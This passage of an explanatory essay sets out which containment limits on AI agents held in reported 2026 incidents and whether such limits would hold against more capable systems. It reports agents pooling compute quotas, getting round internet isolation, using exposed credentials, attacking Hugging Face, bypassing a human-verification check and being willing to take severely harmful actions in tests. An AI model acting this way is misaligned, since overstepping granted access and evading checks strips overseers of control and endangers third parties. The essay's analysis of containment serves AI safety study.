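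The limit on network reach was assumed, but nothing enforced it. Each model worked alone, so there was no pooling. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It believes none of the four would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended.

A system that chooses not to attack needs no limits on its resources, but Anthropic's evidence is a reason not to rely on a model's restraint alone. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points. Another, Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence against this. Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, but after further study it called the model's reasoning biased and its behaviour reckless.

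In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the same model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time. At 30%, the chance that a model would be willing in at least one of ten independent runs is 97%. Anthropic is cautious about how well these figures predict behaviour on real systems.

#### Which limits held

| Limit on the AI system | What should enforce it | What happened in 2026 |
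|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A quota for each run | OpenAI's agents pooled their quotas |
| Network reach | Isolation from the internet | OpenAI's agents got round it, and Anthropic's tests lacked it |
| Permissions | Passwords and access checks | OpenAI's agents shared login details that people had left exposed online |
| Time | The operator, by ending the run | The attack on Hugging Face weakened when many runs ended |
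| Need for human help | Checks that require a person | A demand for a phone number held up one Claude model until it found a service that didn't ask for one |

Time was the most effective limit on the attack, partly by luck. Many runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators don't know why so many ended together, and at that point OpenAI had not connected its agents with the attack.

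### Whether limits would hold against a much more capable system

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot check in advance every option that a system smarter than them will consider. He also expects that a powerful enough system with internet access could pay or persuade people to do its physical work without telling them whom they were helping. If he is right, a defender who meets the condition for protection on every attack path she has listed can still lose to an attack that she did not foresee.

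Even familiar weaknesses can combine into more paths than a person can check. If a network has 20 harmless-looking weaknesses, there are 6,840 ways to use three of them in sequence. A reviewer who spent half an hour on each would need 3,420 hours. In AISI's December test, the models found routes into the network that its designers had not deliberately created. One of the investigators of the July attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. These cases support the claim that capable systems find unlisted paths, but not that they will always find one.

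The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world, and argue that people can keep control of how much power they give AI systems. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform well-equipped people at tasks such as forecasting and persuasion, because they think the tasks themselves limit how well anyone can do. If they are right, the need for human help will remain a useful limit. The events of July count against part of this view, because the agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them.

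Physics limits every system, however intelligent. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. A computer at that limit, using one operation per key, would try all 128-bit keys in less than a trillionth of a second but would need nearly 7 billion billion years to try all 256-bit keys. The limit is so far above the speed of any real computer that it helps a defender only if her safety margin is enormous.

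A defender can protect herself against some attack paths she has not listed by limiting something they all need. A hardware cap on the data leaving a building slows every method of sending a model's weights out over the network, including methods she has never heard of. Ending an agent's run works the same way. OpenAI's agents found a route to the internet that their operator had not foreseen, but they could use it only while they were running. Ending the run would not stop an agent that had copied its weights to computers outside its operator's control.
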